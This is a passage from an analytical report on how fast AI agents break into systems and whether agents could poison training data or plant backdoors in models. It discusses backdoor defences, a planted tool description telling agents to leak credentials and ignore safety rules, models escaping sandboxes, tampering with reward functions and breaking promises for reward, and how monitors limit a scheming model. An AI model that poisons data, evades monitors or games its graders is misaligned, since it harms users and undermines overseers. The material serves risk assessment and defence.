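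Other methods try to remove the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, deleting certain features stopped the model from switching languages, but the features that best detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so deleting only the former could leave the backdoor working. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) proposes a method that includes searching for the text that makes the model's output most malicious. That search could be hard if the planted behaviour looks innocent, such as recommending one company's product. AutoBackdoor's backdoors, some of which did that, still worked most of the time after all four defences that Li and colleagues tried.

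The TrojAI programme made removing backdoors one of its goals in 2022. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues still considered completely removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance an unsolved problem. The methods the programme tried could reduce the danger, but defenders could not be certain that nothing remained. To check, they would need to know every input that might set off the backdoor, because testing with one known trigger could not rule out a second.

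The safest remedy is usually to stop using the model. If someone tampered with it after publication, users can go back to an earlier clean version. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer would have to find the poisoned documents and retrain the model without them, which is very expensive for a large model. The developer could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had built from them.

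## How credible the claims of compromise in minutes or hours are

Attackers and security testers have reportedly used AI agents to break into organisations within hours, and in a few cases within minutes. Most reported times are believable for the part of the attack they cover, but several leave out earlier work, such as obtaining passwords or failed attempts on other targets. No public account of these attacks describes a change to a model's weights or training data.

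To interpret a reported time, readers need to know when the clock started and what access the attacker already had. An attack looks much shorter if the timing begins after the attacker has found a promising weakness, and a working password can save weeks. Readers also need to know what the attacker reached, whether that could shape a model, how much a person directed the attack, and who besides the claimant confirms the account. A victim or the maker of the flawed software can often confirm part of it, but other news reports of the same claim add no evidence.

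### Fast attacks that began with a password

On CNN in November 2026, David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described one of the fastest attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Living on Borrowed Time*, he said more than 30 types of agent had probed a customer's systems at once. The attackers had valid usernames and passwords, and they found a flaw in how the company's application handled two-factor authentication, the extra step that checks a user's identity. They then copied a large amount of data and encrypted the whole file system. Kennedy said this took 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, after its systems began to fail.

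The attackers had the passwords before the 14 minutes began. Kennedy explained that less skilled criminals often trick people into giving up their passwords, then sell the passwords to groups that can carry out an attack. Getting the passwords this way could have taken people days or months. It is unclear whether the 14 minutes include all of the agents' probing, or what instructions the attackers had given them.

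No outsider has confirmed Kennedy's account, and the customer let him discuss only the basics, without giving its name. He was working on the incident, so he probably had good evidence. The time is also physically possible, because a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection can carry about 105 gigabytes in 14 minutes. That is a lot of data for a small company but not for a large one. Nothing he described involved a model or training data.

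Amazon has better evidence of how fast an agent can work, because it recorded an attack on one of its decoys. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that the decoy offered visitors tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. The intruder correctly used the credentials tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, and took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed its approach.

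Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script could not have used them, but it had only moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. The timing is reliable because Amazon controlled the machine. But Amazon had built the decoy to give credentials to anyone who asked, so the test shows how quickly an agent can exploit an unprotected system.

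Credentials also made other fast attacks possible. In *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, Underhill attributes the attack's speed to a combination of exposed credentials, accounts with too many permissions, and automated tools. Security Magazine reports an attack that took less than an hour, in which the intruders collected cloud credentials from a machine they had compromised, used them to find another key, and copied a database.

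Only a password may protect the account that controls a popular dataset. An agent that already had the password could poison the dataset almost immediately, so the speed of the attack would be weak evidence of the agent's hacking ability. It would be more useful to know how the agent got the password.

### Eleven minutes in a 48-hour campaign

Amazon reported on November 20, 2026 that agents had found and exploited a zero-day in about 11 minutes. The agents ran on Cairn, a free program that uses language models for penetration testing. Their operator, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, had left a Cairn server open to the internet. Amazon used the server's records to reconstruct about 48 hours of attacks on universities in East Asia, starting on September 8. The operator gave the agents a list of internet addresses and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability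 to run commands on a machine.

IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* quotes Amazon's description of the 11 minutes, which began when the agents mapped the requests that a program called MONAI Label would accept and ended when they could write files anywhere on its server. The agents had identified the program before the 11 minutes began, and they still did not control the server at the end.

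They took control in a later session, when they used the same flaw to plant a file that gave them root access, the highest level of permission. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* gets this wrong, although the article correctly describes two sessions.

The agents had spent much longer on failed attacks elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes how they tried several methods against a database at one university for 16 hours without success. They spent another six hours trying more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, after collecting about 80 real usernames from staff directories, research papers and other public pages. The two failures took 22 hours in total, about 120 times as long as the 11-minute success.

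The 11 minutes therefore show how quickly the agents exploited a weak program once they had found one, but not how long it would take to break into a particular university. The operator would apparently accept access to any of the addresses on the list, so the agents could move on until they found an easier target.

The operator chose the universities and the goal, and the agents worked out the steps. The operator later stepped in for one session, gave them a route into a second university that ran the same software, and told them to attack other machines there.

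The software's maintainers have confirmed the most important part of Amazon's report, that the flaw was real. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), they published a security advisory on November 18 and a corrected version on November 22, and rated the flaw critical. The only evidence for how long the agents took to find it is Amazon's reading of the Cairn server's records.

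Of these cases, this one came closest to training data. Researchers use MONAI Label to label medical images for AI, and the program can also train models. The agents used its training function to start the process that ran their planted file. With root access, they could have changed any image labels or models stored on the server. No published account reports that they did, and changing them would not have helped the agents get shell access.

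The maintainers advised anyone who had exposed an older version to an untrusted network to look for suspicious file changes before restarting the service. That should help to find planted programs, but a few altered labels would be harder to spot because researchers change labels in their normal work.

### The fastest attacks and the usual ones

The FBI's best-known figure, under three hours from initial targeting to privileged access, is also for a few fast cases. It comes from a November 13, 2026 advisory about ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program that connects to outside language models. The advisory's summary, reproduced in RedState's *The FBI Just Issued a Chilling Warning About ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), gives that time for "some intrusions". It doesn't say how many were that fast, how many took longer or how many failed. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking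 Tool Breaches Networks* omits "some" from its headline, but the article explains that three hours is a fastest case, not an average.

The FBI also doesn't say in its summary what access the attackers had at the start of the three-hour intrusions. In other ARTEX attacks, stolen access or weak security helped them. IBTimes Australia reports that they stole about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. In another campaign, they used compromised application identities from ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computer systems, to try to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* describes these as attempts, not confirmed breaches.

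The FBI has no security product to sell, and Amazon has separate evidence that criminals use ARTEX. CJ Moses, an Amazon security chief, writes that the company's decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents between October 3 and November 5, including the agents' working notes from attacks on other systems. Amazon could not verify the successes recorded in the notes. Amazon was right to be cautious, because the agent in the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed had reported passwords that did not work.

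The attacks described here would not have poisoned AI models. The agents were looking for keys to commercial AI services, and the attackers used stolen keys to pay for more searching. Such a key usually lets someone query a model at another person's expense, but doesn't let them change its weights.

Larger samples suggest that most successful attacks take much longer than the headline cases. The security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels. According to Help Net Security, roughly one in ten of their tasks had succeeded, and those took just under 23 hours on average.

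An average of 23 hours is compatible with a few very fast successes. Suppose that the times of *n* successful attacks vary at random around an average of μ, with short times more common than long ones. If they follow the exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, the fastest of them will on average take

$$\frac{\mu}{n}$$

If the times are exponentially distributed with an average of 23 hours, the fastest of 100 successes would take about 14 minutes on average. Real attacks may not follow this distribution. NorForge also timed whole tasks, while Amazon's 11 minutes covered only part of one. But the calculation shows why the record time will keep falling as attackers run more agents, even if the agents get no faster.

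The time before an attack begins may be getting shorter too. Computertrends reports that the median time before someone first contacted a new Amazon decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest contact came after 87 seconds. These figures include ordinary automated scanning, so they don't show how much of the change is due to AI. Even so, an organisation can't expect a newly exposed server to go unnoticed for long.

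Other results also make compromise within several hours credible for the most capable models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy network took just over five hours, and the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access within 13 hours of first running code there. Evidence for complete attacks in a few minutes is much weaker unless the attacker starts with a password or the target is almost undefended.

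### What testers could reach at McKinsey and Anthropic

On February 28, 2026, the security startup CodeWall used an agent to attack Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent began with only a domain name and had full read and write access to Lilli's main database within two hours. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 types of request, 22 of which did not require a login. One of these had a flaw that let the agent send its own commands to the database.

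CodeWall says this gave access to 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli consults. The database also held the system prompts that control how Lilli answers. Someone who changed those prompts could have immediately altered the advice Lilli gave McKinsey's consultants, without training a model.

Rewriting the prompts would be a serious attack on an AI system, but it would not plant a backdoor in the model. McKinsey could undo it by restoring the original prompts, and a copy of the underlying model would not carry the changes. CodeWall does not claim to have reached any weights or training data. It says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts, but describes its own tests as limited to verifying the flaws, so it apparently changed nothing.

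McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within a day, according to The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter*. The company also said a forensic investigation had found no unauthorised access to client data. This doesn't necessarily contradict CodeWall, which says its agent retrieved an employee's identifier. The agent could have done that without opening any client's files.

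Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, considers the attack technically sound but criticises CodeWall for not distinguishing between the data its agent could have reached, the data it opened and the data it copied. For example, the figure of 46.5 million messages might be the number of rows in the database rather than the number of messages the agent read. Kiledjian also questions the two-hour figure, because attacks of this type usually extract data slowly and CodeWall published no screenshots or samples of the commands it used. CodeWall's claim that changing a prompt leaves no trace in the logs is also too strong, since some companies record changes to their databases.

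CodeWall says that no person guided the agent during the attack and that the agent itself suggested McKinsey as a target, though people decided to go ahead. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) repeats the two-hour time and the lack of human guidance as facts, but McKinsey's reported reply confirms only the flaw. The flaw was real and probably easy for an agent to exploit, but nobody has independently established that the agent gained full write access in two hours.

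CodeWall soon made a similar claim about Jack & Jill, a recruiting company that uses AI agents to interview people. CodeWall's agent reportedly combined four flaws within an hour and gained administrator access to a company account, including its job listings and AI assistant. According to The Decoder, Jack & Jill fixed the flaws, but nobody had independently verified the details. There is no sign that the agent reached any model's weights there either.

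A break-in at an AI developer could be much more relevant to poisoning. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that agents from the startup Cathedral used flaws in other companies' software to enter Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and staff messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, and had reached contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not accessed source code or model weights.

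The 12 hours do not include the several days Cathedral's human researchers had already spent trying and failing to get in. The agents may have started from scratch or benefited from what the researchers had learned. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk* adds that too little detail has been published to tell how much of the attack the agents carried out by themselves.

Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, and it accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. The two companies disagree about how serious the incident was, but both say Cathedral gained access.

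Access to office systems can still help an attacker reach a model later, if those systems contain credentials. The attacker would then have to get past the separate protections around the training systems. The Cathedral incident doesn't show how hard that would be at Anthropic.

### How much a person directed a ten-hour attack

Unit 42, the research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attack that came closer to planting something lasting. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published by Unit 42, describes how a criminal used several AI agents to break into an unnamed company and demand a ransom. The agents searched the company's code for passwords, took over the system that stored its secrets, and obtained keys to its cloud AI services. This took less than ten hours. Unit 42 thinks several human teams would have needed about two weeks.

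The ten hours include the time the attacker took to break in through a public service. Unit 42 does not say how long the attacker spent beforehand choosing the company or preparing the tools. The two weeks are an estimate of how long people would have taken, so the time saved is uncertain.

Unit 42 writes in its introduction that the AI breached the network "autonomously", but its diagram of the attack shows a person setting the objectives and making the important decisions, while the agents carried out the steps, shared results and adapted their plans. Part of the evidence that agents were involved is the attacker's own claim during the ransom negotiations. The investigators also found files and scripts that looked like the work of AI agents. No one outside Unit 42 has publicly confirmed the timeline.

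The attacker also tried to plant ordinary software backdoors, not model backdoors, in files that control how the company sets up its cloud systems. The attempt failed because the company's rules blocked unapproved changes to the code, so even an intruder with administrator's credentials could not easily alter a protected file. The same kind of rule could protect a dataset if the reviewers recognised the poison.

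The stolen AI keys let the attacker run models on the victim's account. Unit 42 says the attacker used the company's AI services as computing power for further attacks. In some companies, such keys might also give access to fine-tuned models or their training data, but Unit 42 does not say whether these did.

Attackers who use agents sometimes change information as well as steal it. UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found a zero-day vulnerability in 11 minutes* mentions another group that ran 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations and compromised at least ten. The agents altered a document used for voting on industry standards. An attacker with a similar aim might also want to alter training data, though there is no report that this group did.

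### The claims side by side

| Target | Reported time | What the time covers | Access at the start | Human role | Anything that shapes a model? | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, described by Kennedy | 14 minutes | Bypassing two-factor authentication to encrypting all files; may include some probing | Valid passwords | Not described | None reported | None |
| East Asian university | About 11 minutes | Mapping a program to writing files on its server | None reported | Chose the targets and goal; stepped in once later | A server for labelling training images; no tampering reported | Software's maintainers confirmed the flaw, not the time |
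| McKinsey's Lilli | Within 2 hours | Start of the test to database access | None | Approved the target | Prompts and reference documents; no tampering reported | McKinsey confirmed the flaw, not the time |
| Anthropic | Under 12 hours | Launching the agents to entering business systems, after days of human failure | None reported | Unclear | No weights or source code | Anthropic confirmed limited access |
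| Some ARTEX victims | Under 3 hours | Initial targeting to privileged access | Not stated | Gave the agents instructions | None reported | Amazon saw ARTEX in use, but not these intrusions |
| Unnamed company, ransomware | Under 10 hours | Breaching a public service to controlling cloud systems | Not stated | Set objectives and made important decisions | Keys to AI services; no tampering reported | None |

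Most of the organisations behind these figures stand to gain from them. CodeWall ends its account by looking for customers, Unit 42 promotes its service for defending against AI attacks, and Cathedral works on cyber operations for the US military and government. Amazon sells cloud security, and Kennedy was describing an attack on his own customer. But the victims have reasons to play the attacks down. Anthropic, for instance, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

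These interests don't make the figures false. Companies that investigate break-ins are often the only outsiders who see the records, and McKinsey and MONAI Label's maintainers are unlikely to have fixed flaws that didn't exist. A bigger problem is that companies choose which cases to publish. CodeWall's two successes don't show how many other companies its agent failed to enter. Amazon and NorForge are more convincing on this point because they also reported long failures.

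### Breaking in, altering a model and waiting for the poison to work

Even an accurate break-in time covers only part of the time needed to plant hidden behaviour in a model. The attacker needs time to prepare the tampering as well. If the tampering is in training data, the attacker must also wait for a developer to collect the data, train a model on it and put that model into use.

Altering a model can be very quick. Paxton-Fear's backdoor took about an hour and cost less than $100, but she already had a copy of the model and did not need to break into anything. Adding that hour to Amazon's 11 minutes does not show that an agent could poison a widely used model in 71 minutes, because the altered model would still be the attacker's own copy, and other people would not be downloading theirs from the university's server.

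The two times can be added if the break-in gives the attacker control of a popular model's official page or of the system that stores its weights. The attacker could prepare the altered weights in advance and upload them as soon as they got in. This is the quickest way to reach many users and might well take less than a day. None of the six cases in the table is known to have given an attacker this kind of write access.

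Poisoned training data takes longer to have an effect because the attacker doesn't control when a developer collects it, trains on it or releases the model. Most of GPT-4's training text, for example, dated from before the end of September 2021, and OpenAI released the model about 18 months later, in March 2023. Developers now release models much more often, but an attacker still has to wait for them to train one.

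If *B* is the time to break in, *A* the time to prepare and make the alteration, and *W* the wait before the trained model is in use, the total is

$$T=B+A+W$$

Suppose the wait is six months and altering the data takes almost no time. Cutting the break-in from two weeks to ten hours, the improvement Unit 42 estimated, would shorten the total by only about 7 per cent. The backdoor would then stay inactive until its trigger appeared, which could add more months.

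The wait also gives defenders a chance to remove the poison. If they had a 10 per cent chance of finding and removing it each month, the poison would have about a 53 per cent chance of lasting six months, however fast the break-in was. But a long wait can make the attack harder to investigate, because the company may have deleted its records of the break-in by the time the model misbehaves.

Some kinds of tampering could take effect with little or no delay. A small team might label images and train a model on the same MONAI Label server within a day, so poisoned labels there could quickly affect the model, though it might never leave the university. Changes to Lilli's prompts or documents would affect its next answers.

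In August 2026, an attacker appears to have tested another method that would take effect immediately. Computertrends reports that someone tried to add false tool descriptions to an Amazon decoy that imitated a service for AI agents. The descriptions contained hidden instructions for any agent that connected to send its credentials to an outside server, write ransomware or ignore safety rules. No agent loaded the descriptions, and the attacker later deleted the files. Removing such instructions normally stops them from working, unless they have already entered another model's training data, as in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment.

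Faster break-ins make it harder to stop an intruder before they change anything. Anthropic shut Cathedral out on the day it noticed the activity, but an intruder can edit a dataset in a minute, so a same-day response would probably come too late to prevent the edit. It could still come months before anyone trained on the data, leaving defenders time to restore a clean copy if they could work out what had changed.

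## The argument for concern and the objections to it

The argument for concern is strongest for misuse, because people already order agents to attack computer systems and could order them to plant a backdoor. It is weaker for reckless agents, which might damage training data but have little reason to hide a trigger in it. The argument for concern about sabotage depends on an agent having a lasting aim of its own and pursuing it through a later model, and there is little public evidence that any agent does this.

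### Three versions of the argument

Each version needs a premise for every link in the chain. For misuse, the premises are:

1. Some people want to plant hidden behaviour in AI models and will order agents to do it.
2. Some of those agents will gain write access to training data or a published model.
3. Some of their tampering will take effect in a model that other people use.
4. Some of it will escape notice until the trigger appears.
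5. Some triggers will appear when the model is in a position to do serious damage.

If all five are true, people will sometimes cause serious harm by having agents poison models. How often depends on the number of attempts and how likely each one is to succeed.

There is good evidence that people want to misuse agents. NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic found spyware vendors, state-sponsored propagandists and others misusing its models. Anthropic said elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills. But none of the cases NDTV describes involved poisoning a model, so they don't show that attackers want to use agents for that purpose.

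For reckless task pursuit, the premises are:

1. Agents will sometimes change data or models without permission because it helps them finish a task.
2. Some of them will have write access as part of their job, or will find a way to get it.
3. Some of the changes will enter a training run and teach a model something harmful.
4. The people responsible for the data will mistake some of these changes for ordinary work.
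5. Some of the resulting models will do serious damage, although nobody planted a trigger.

The harm here would be an accident. An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests how agents might become this reckless. Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of practice tasks where cheating could earn rewards. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, the program that scores its practice work. Anthropic ran several of its public models through the same hacking simulations, and none behaved as badly. Changing the reward function also changes what further training teaches an agent, so an agent could corrupt training without planning to influence a later model.

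For sabotage, the premises are:

1. Some agent will have an aim that outlasts its task, and will expect a later model to serve that aim.
2. It will have write access to the later model's training data, or will gain it.
3. It will write examples that pass the aim on and survive the rest of the training.
4. It will hide this from the people and programs that monitor it.
5. The later model will get an opportunity to do serious damage in pursuit of the aim.

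Write access may be the easiest condition to meet in this version, because a developer might give it to an agent that helps prepare training data. The premise about motive is the weakest.

### Multiplying the chances

The chance that one agent completes the chain is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier links held. Let *A* stand for an attempt, *W* for write access, *E* for poison that takes effect, *U* for tampering that goes unnoticed and *H* for serious harm:

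$$P=P(A)\,P(W\mid A)\,P(E\mid A,W)\,P(U\mid A,W,E)\,P(H\mid A,W,E,U)$$

Suppose that an agent has made an attempt, and that the other four chances are 5, 30, 50 and 20 per cent. These numbers are invented. The attempt then succeeds with probability

$$0.05\times0.3\times0.5\times0.2=0.0015$$

or about once in 670 tries. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 14 per cent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 have a 78 per cent chance.

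The three versions differ mainly in the predicted number of attempts. A criminal group can order 1,000 attempts whenever it likes. Sabotage might be extremely rare per agent and still happen. If one agent task in ten million led to an attempt, a billion tasks would produce about 100.

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when one weakness affects several links. Suppose that one dataset site in ten is badly run. At a badly run site, 41 per cent of attempts gain write access and 95 per cent of the resulting edits go unnoticed. At the other sites, the figures are 1 and 45 per cent. Averaged over all the sites, the chances are still 5 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 2.5 per cent. But the chance that an agent gains write access and its edit goes unnoticed is

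$$0.1\times0.41\times0.95+0.9\times0.01\times0.45\approx0.043$$

or 4.3 per cent. The agents that get in are mostly at badly run sites, where their edits are also more likely to go unnoticed. This raises the chance of completing the chain from 0.15 to about 0.26 per cent.

When many developers depend on one site, such as Hugging Face, agents' attempts against it also tend to succeed or fail together. If agents made 1,000 attempts at randomly chosen sites, the chance of at least one success would be about 92 per cent. If they made all 1,000 at one randomly chosen site, the chance would be about 31 per cent, because the site would probably be well run. The average number of successes is 2.6 in both cases, but with a single site there would usually be none, and about 23 if the site was badly run. Reliance on one hub therefore increases the chance of both a year with no successes and a year with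 many, so several years without a success would be weak evidence that the hub was safe.

Nobody can yet replace these invented numbers with good estimates. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of how people might lose control of AI "nascent" and writes that it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead. The calculation shows which facts would change the answer, but not whether the risk is large or small.

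### Why poisoning could be worse than an ordinary break-in

After an ordinary break-in, a company can replace its passwords, rebuild its machines and fix the vulnerability the intruder used. None of this removes what a model has already learned from poisoned data. The company would have to connect the model's behaviour to the break-in, possibly months later, and then retrain or withdraw the model.

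The repair is much easier if the developer finds the poison early. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from a copy saved before the model learned the behaviour. No attacker was involved, but a developer that caught poison this early could do the same, though going back is much harder once the model is public.

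A poisoned model can also affect far more victims than the original break-in. Every customer of a coding assistant uses the same weights, so the attacker doesn't need to break into each customer's network. The number harmed may still be small, because an attacker might choose a trigger that affects only one company.

The tampering may then pass to other models. Suppose each poisoned model has *m* direct descendants, and each of these inherits the hidden behaviour with probability *s*. If the same is true in every generation, the average number of poisoned models *g* generations later is

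$$(ms)^g$$

When a company trains one successor at a time, *m* is 1, and the behaviour tends to die out. If *s* is 50 per cent, it has a one in eight chance of lasting three generations. But if a popular open-weight model has 20 fine-tuned versions, about six will inherit the behaviour even if *s* is only 30 per cent. Growth would probably slow after that, because most fine-tuned versions have few descendants of their own.

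Hidden behaviour could last much longer if each model planted it again in the next. A teacher model can do this accidentally when developers train a student on its output, and a sabotaging model would do it deliberately. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a related attack in which an insider gives later models a secret loyalty. The insider does this using a model that obeys any request, for example by hacking in and adding untracked training data. If the planted behaviour is to obey whoever supplies a password, copies of the model could share the password, and the attacker could use it to take over the models that are supposed to report the attack.

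According to Forethought, such attacks could be catastrophic only when AI is much more capable than it is today. With current models, the more likely harms are stolen passwords and flawed code. Ordinary hackers also cause these harms, but those from poisoned models differ in how long they last and how far they spread.

### What developers' own risk reports conclude

Anthropic has assessed the sabotage version of this argument several times. Its pilot report from October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) listed poisoned training data and code backdoors among the possible pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic assessed the same two pathways for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They are also among the eight pathways in its August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use.

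In the August report, Anthropic calculates risk much as the product above does. For each kind of misalignment, it considers how likely it is to occur, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. A backdoor would be what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular situations. Anthropic expects little harm from unknown problems of this kind, but acknowledges that some may be harder to find and more harmful than it thinks.

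Anthropic has a separate category for misalignment that a person or an AI creates on purpose, including by poisoning data, and rates the risk as low. It argues that a capable backdoor would be hard to get past its training process and monitoring, and that few people would have a motive to try.

Much of the rest depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. If this is true, a model that tried to do catastrophic damage would probably need several tries, and monitoring would catch at least one of them. Suppose that monitors catch each try with probability *d*, and that people then stop the model for good. If a try that escapes the monitors succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the model ever succeeds is

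$$\frac{(1-d)p}{d+(1-d)p}$$

If *p* is 1 per cent, an unmonitored model that kept trying would eventually succeed. A monitor that caught one try in ten would cut its chance of success to about 8 per cent, and one that caught half would cut it to about 1 per cent. Even a mediocre monitor therefore partly offsets the effect of repeated attempts.

This calculation holds only if people act on what the monitor finds. OpenAI's staff discovered their agents' message board in June 2026 and let the test continue. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would do much better, because it overlooked its own models' break-ins until it searched old records in response to OpenAI's incident. The calculation also doesn't apply to agents run by criminals, because nobody can stop all of them after catching one.

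Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's analysis concentrates on deliberate harm. OpenAI's agents mostly did harm incidentally while pursuing something else, and they corrupted part of the training. This focus leaves a serious gap for anyone using the report to judge the whole risk of poisoning, because there is better evidence for recklessness than for sabotage.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The company's individual claims would have supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

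METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic's "low" rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

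The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues did not test the models or the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. The reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they kept all their conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing is worrying because a rating that depends on models' limited ability will go out of date as they improve. GPT-6.2 Astra has already taken over a test network that AISI expected to defeat every model released in 2026. But breaking into a network is a different skill from hiding a plan from monitors, so progress in one doesn't show how fast models are improving at the other.

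### What a study of reward-seeking shows about motive

An agent might behave well because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it has learned what earns a high score. During training, the two usually produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

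The researchers trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leaders preferred. One copy trained on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which said that the grader rewarded finishing a task while the leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a copy did what its documents said the grader rewarded, that was evidence of reward-seeking.

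They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent. The odds of an event with probability *r* are

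$$\frac{r}{1-r}$$

so the change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version, but only by about 2 in the early one.

The late version broke promises about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so it was already behaving as if the grader rewarded finishing the task. The change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

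Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests on harmless questions about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader over users and OpenAI's leaders as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, its choices changed comparatively little. The researchers also compared an open-weight OpenAI model with versions of it that others had trained to cheat. Beliefs about the grader had an average effect of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the versions trained to cheat.

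These results support the argument about recklessness. A model that breaks a promise to earn a reward might also alter a dataset to earn one, and more training of the same kind could make this worse.

They are much weaker evidence of sabotage. If a model is only pursuing a higher score, planting a trigger that will affect a different model next year does not help it. Tampering with its own grader is more likely to raise its score. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case, a reward-seeking model might try to take control of the process that rewards it.

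However, a model might also seek reward as a means to something else. It could please its graders so that its developers leave its real aim unchanged or give it more influence later, which would be close to the motive that sabotage requires. The study's test doesn't distinguish such a model from one that seeks reward for its own sake, because both would follow the grader while someone was watching. The result is compatible with a hidden aim but does not show that one exists.

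The study also makes good results in safety tests less reassuring. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, those results are weaker evidence of how it will behave when it expects no grader. This applies to AISI's simulated scenarios, in which none of the four Claude models started sabotage on its own initiative.

Højmark and colleagues studied unfinished versions of o3 and limit their claims to the tasks they tested. Safety training might reduce the effect, but they doubt that such training would reliably remove it, because a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what its trainers want will score as well as one that shares their aims.

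### Whether agents would do it unasked

People run huge numbers of agents, and nobody has reported one poisoning training data to further its own goals. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, finds little evidence in cases such as the Hugging Face break-in that agents act of their own volition. The writers say they have no special expertise in AI, but the investigators who read the agents' reasoning reached a similar conclusion.

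The lack of reports is less reassuring for poisoning than for a more visible attack. People soon notice when an agent deletes a database, but a few hundred false documents could sit in a dataset for years. Tests also can't detect very low rates of sabotage. AISI's result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 per cent, and in the earlier example, a rate of one attempt in ten million tasks was enough to produce 100 attempts. But this argument shows only that rare sabotage is possible, so anyone who believes the rate is above zero needs separate evidence about motive.

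The summer's break-ins don't provide evidence of secret plans. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found that the models had no aim beyond the assigned exercise and didn't try to hide what they had done.

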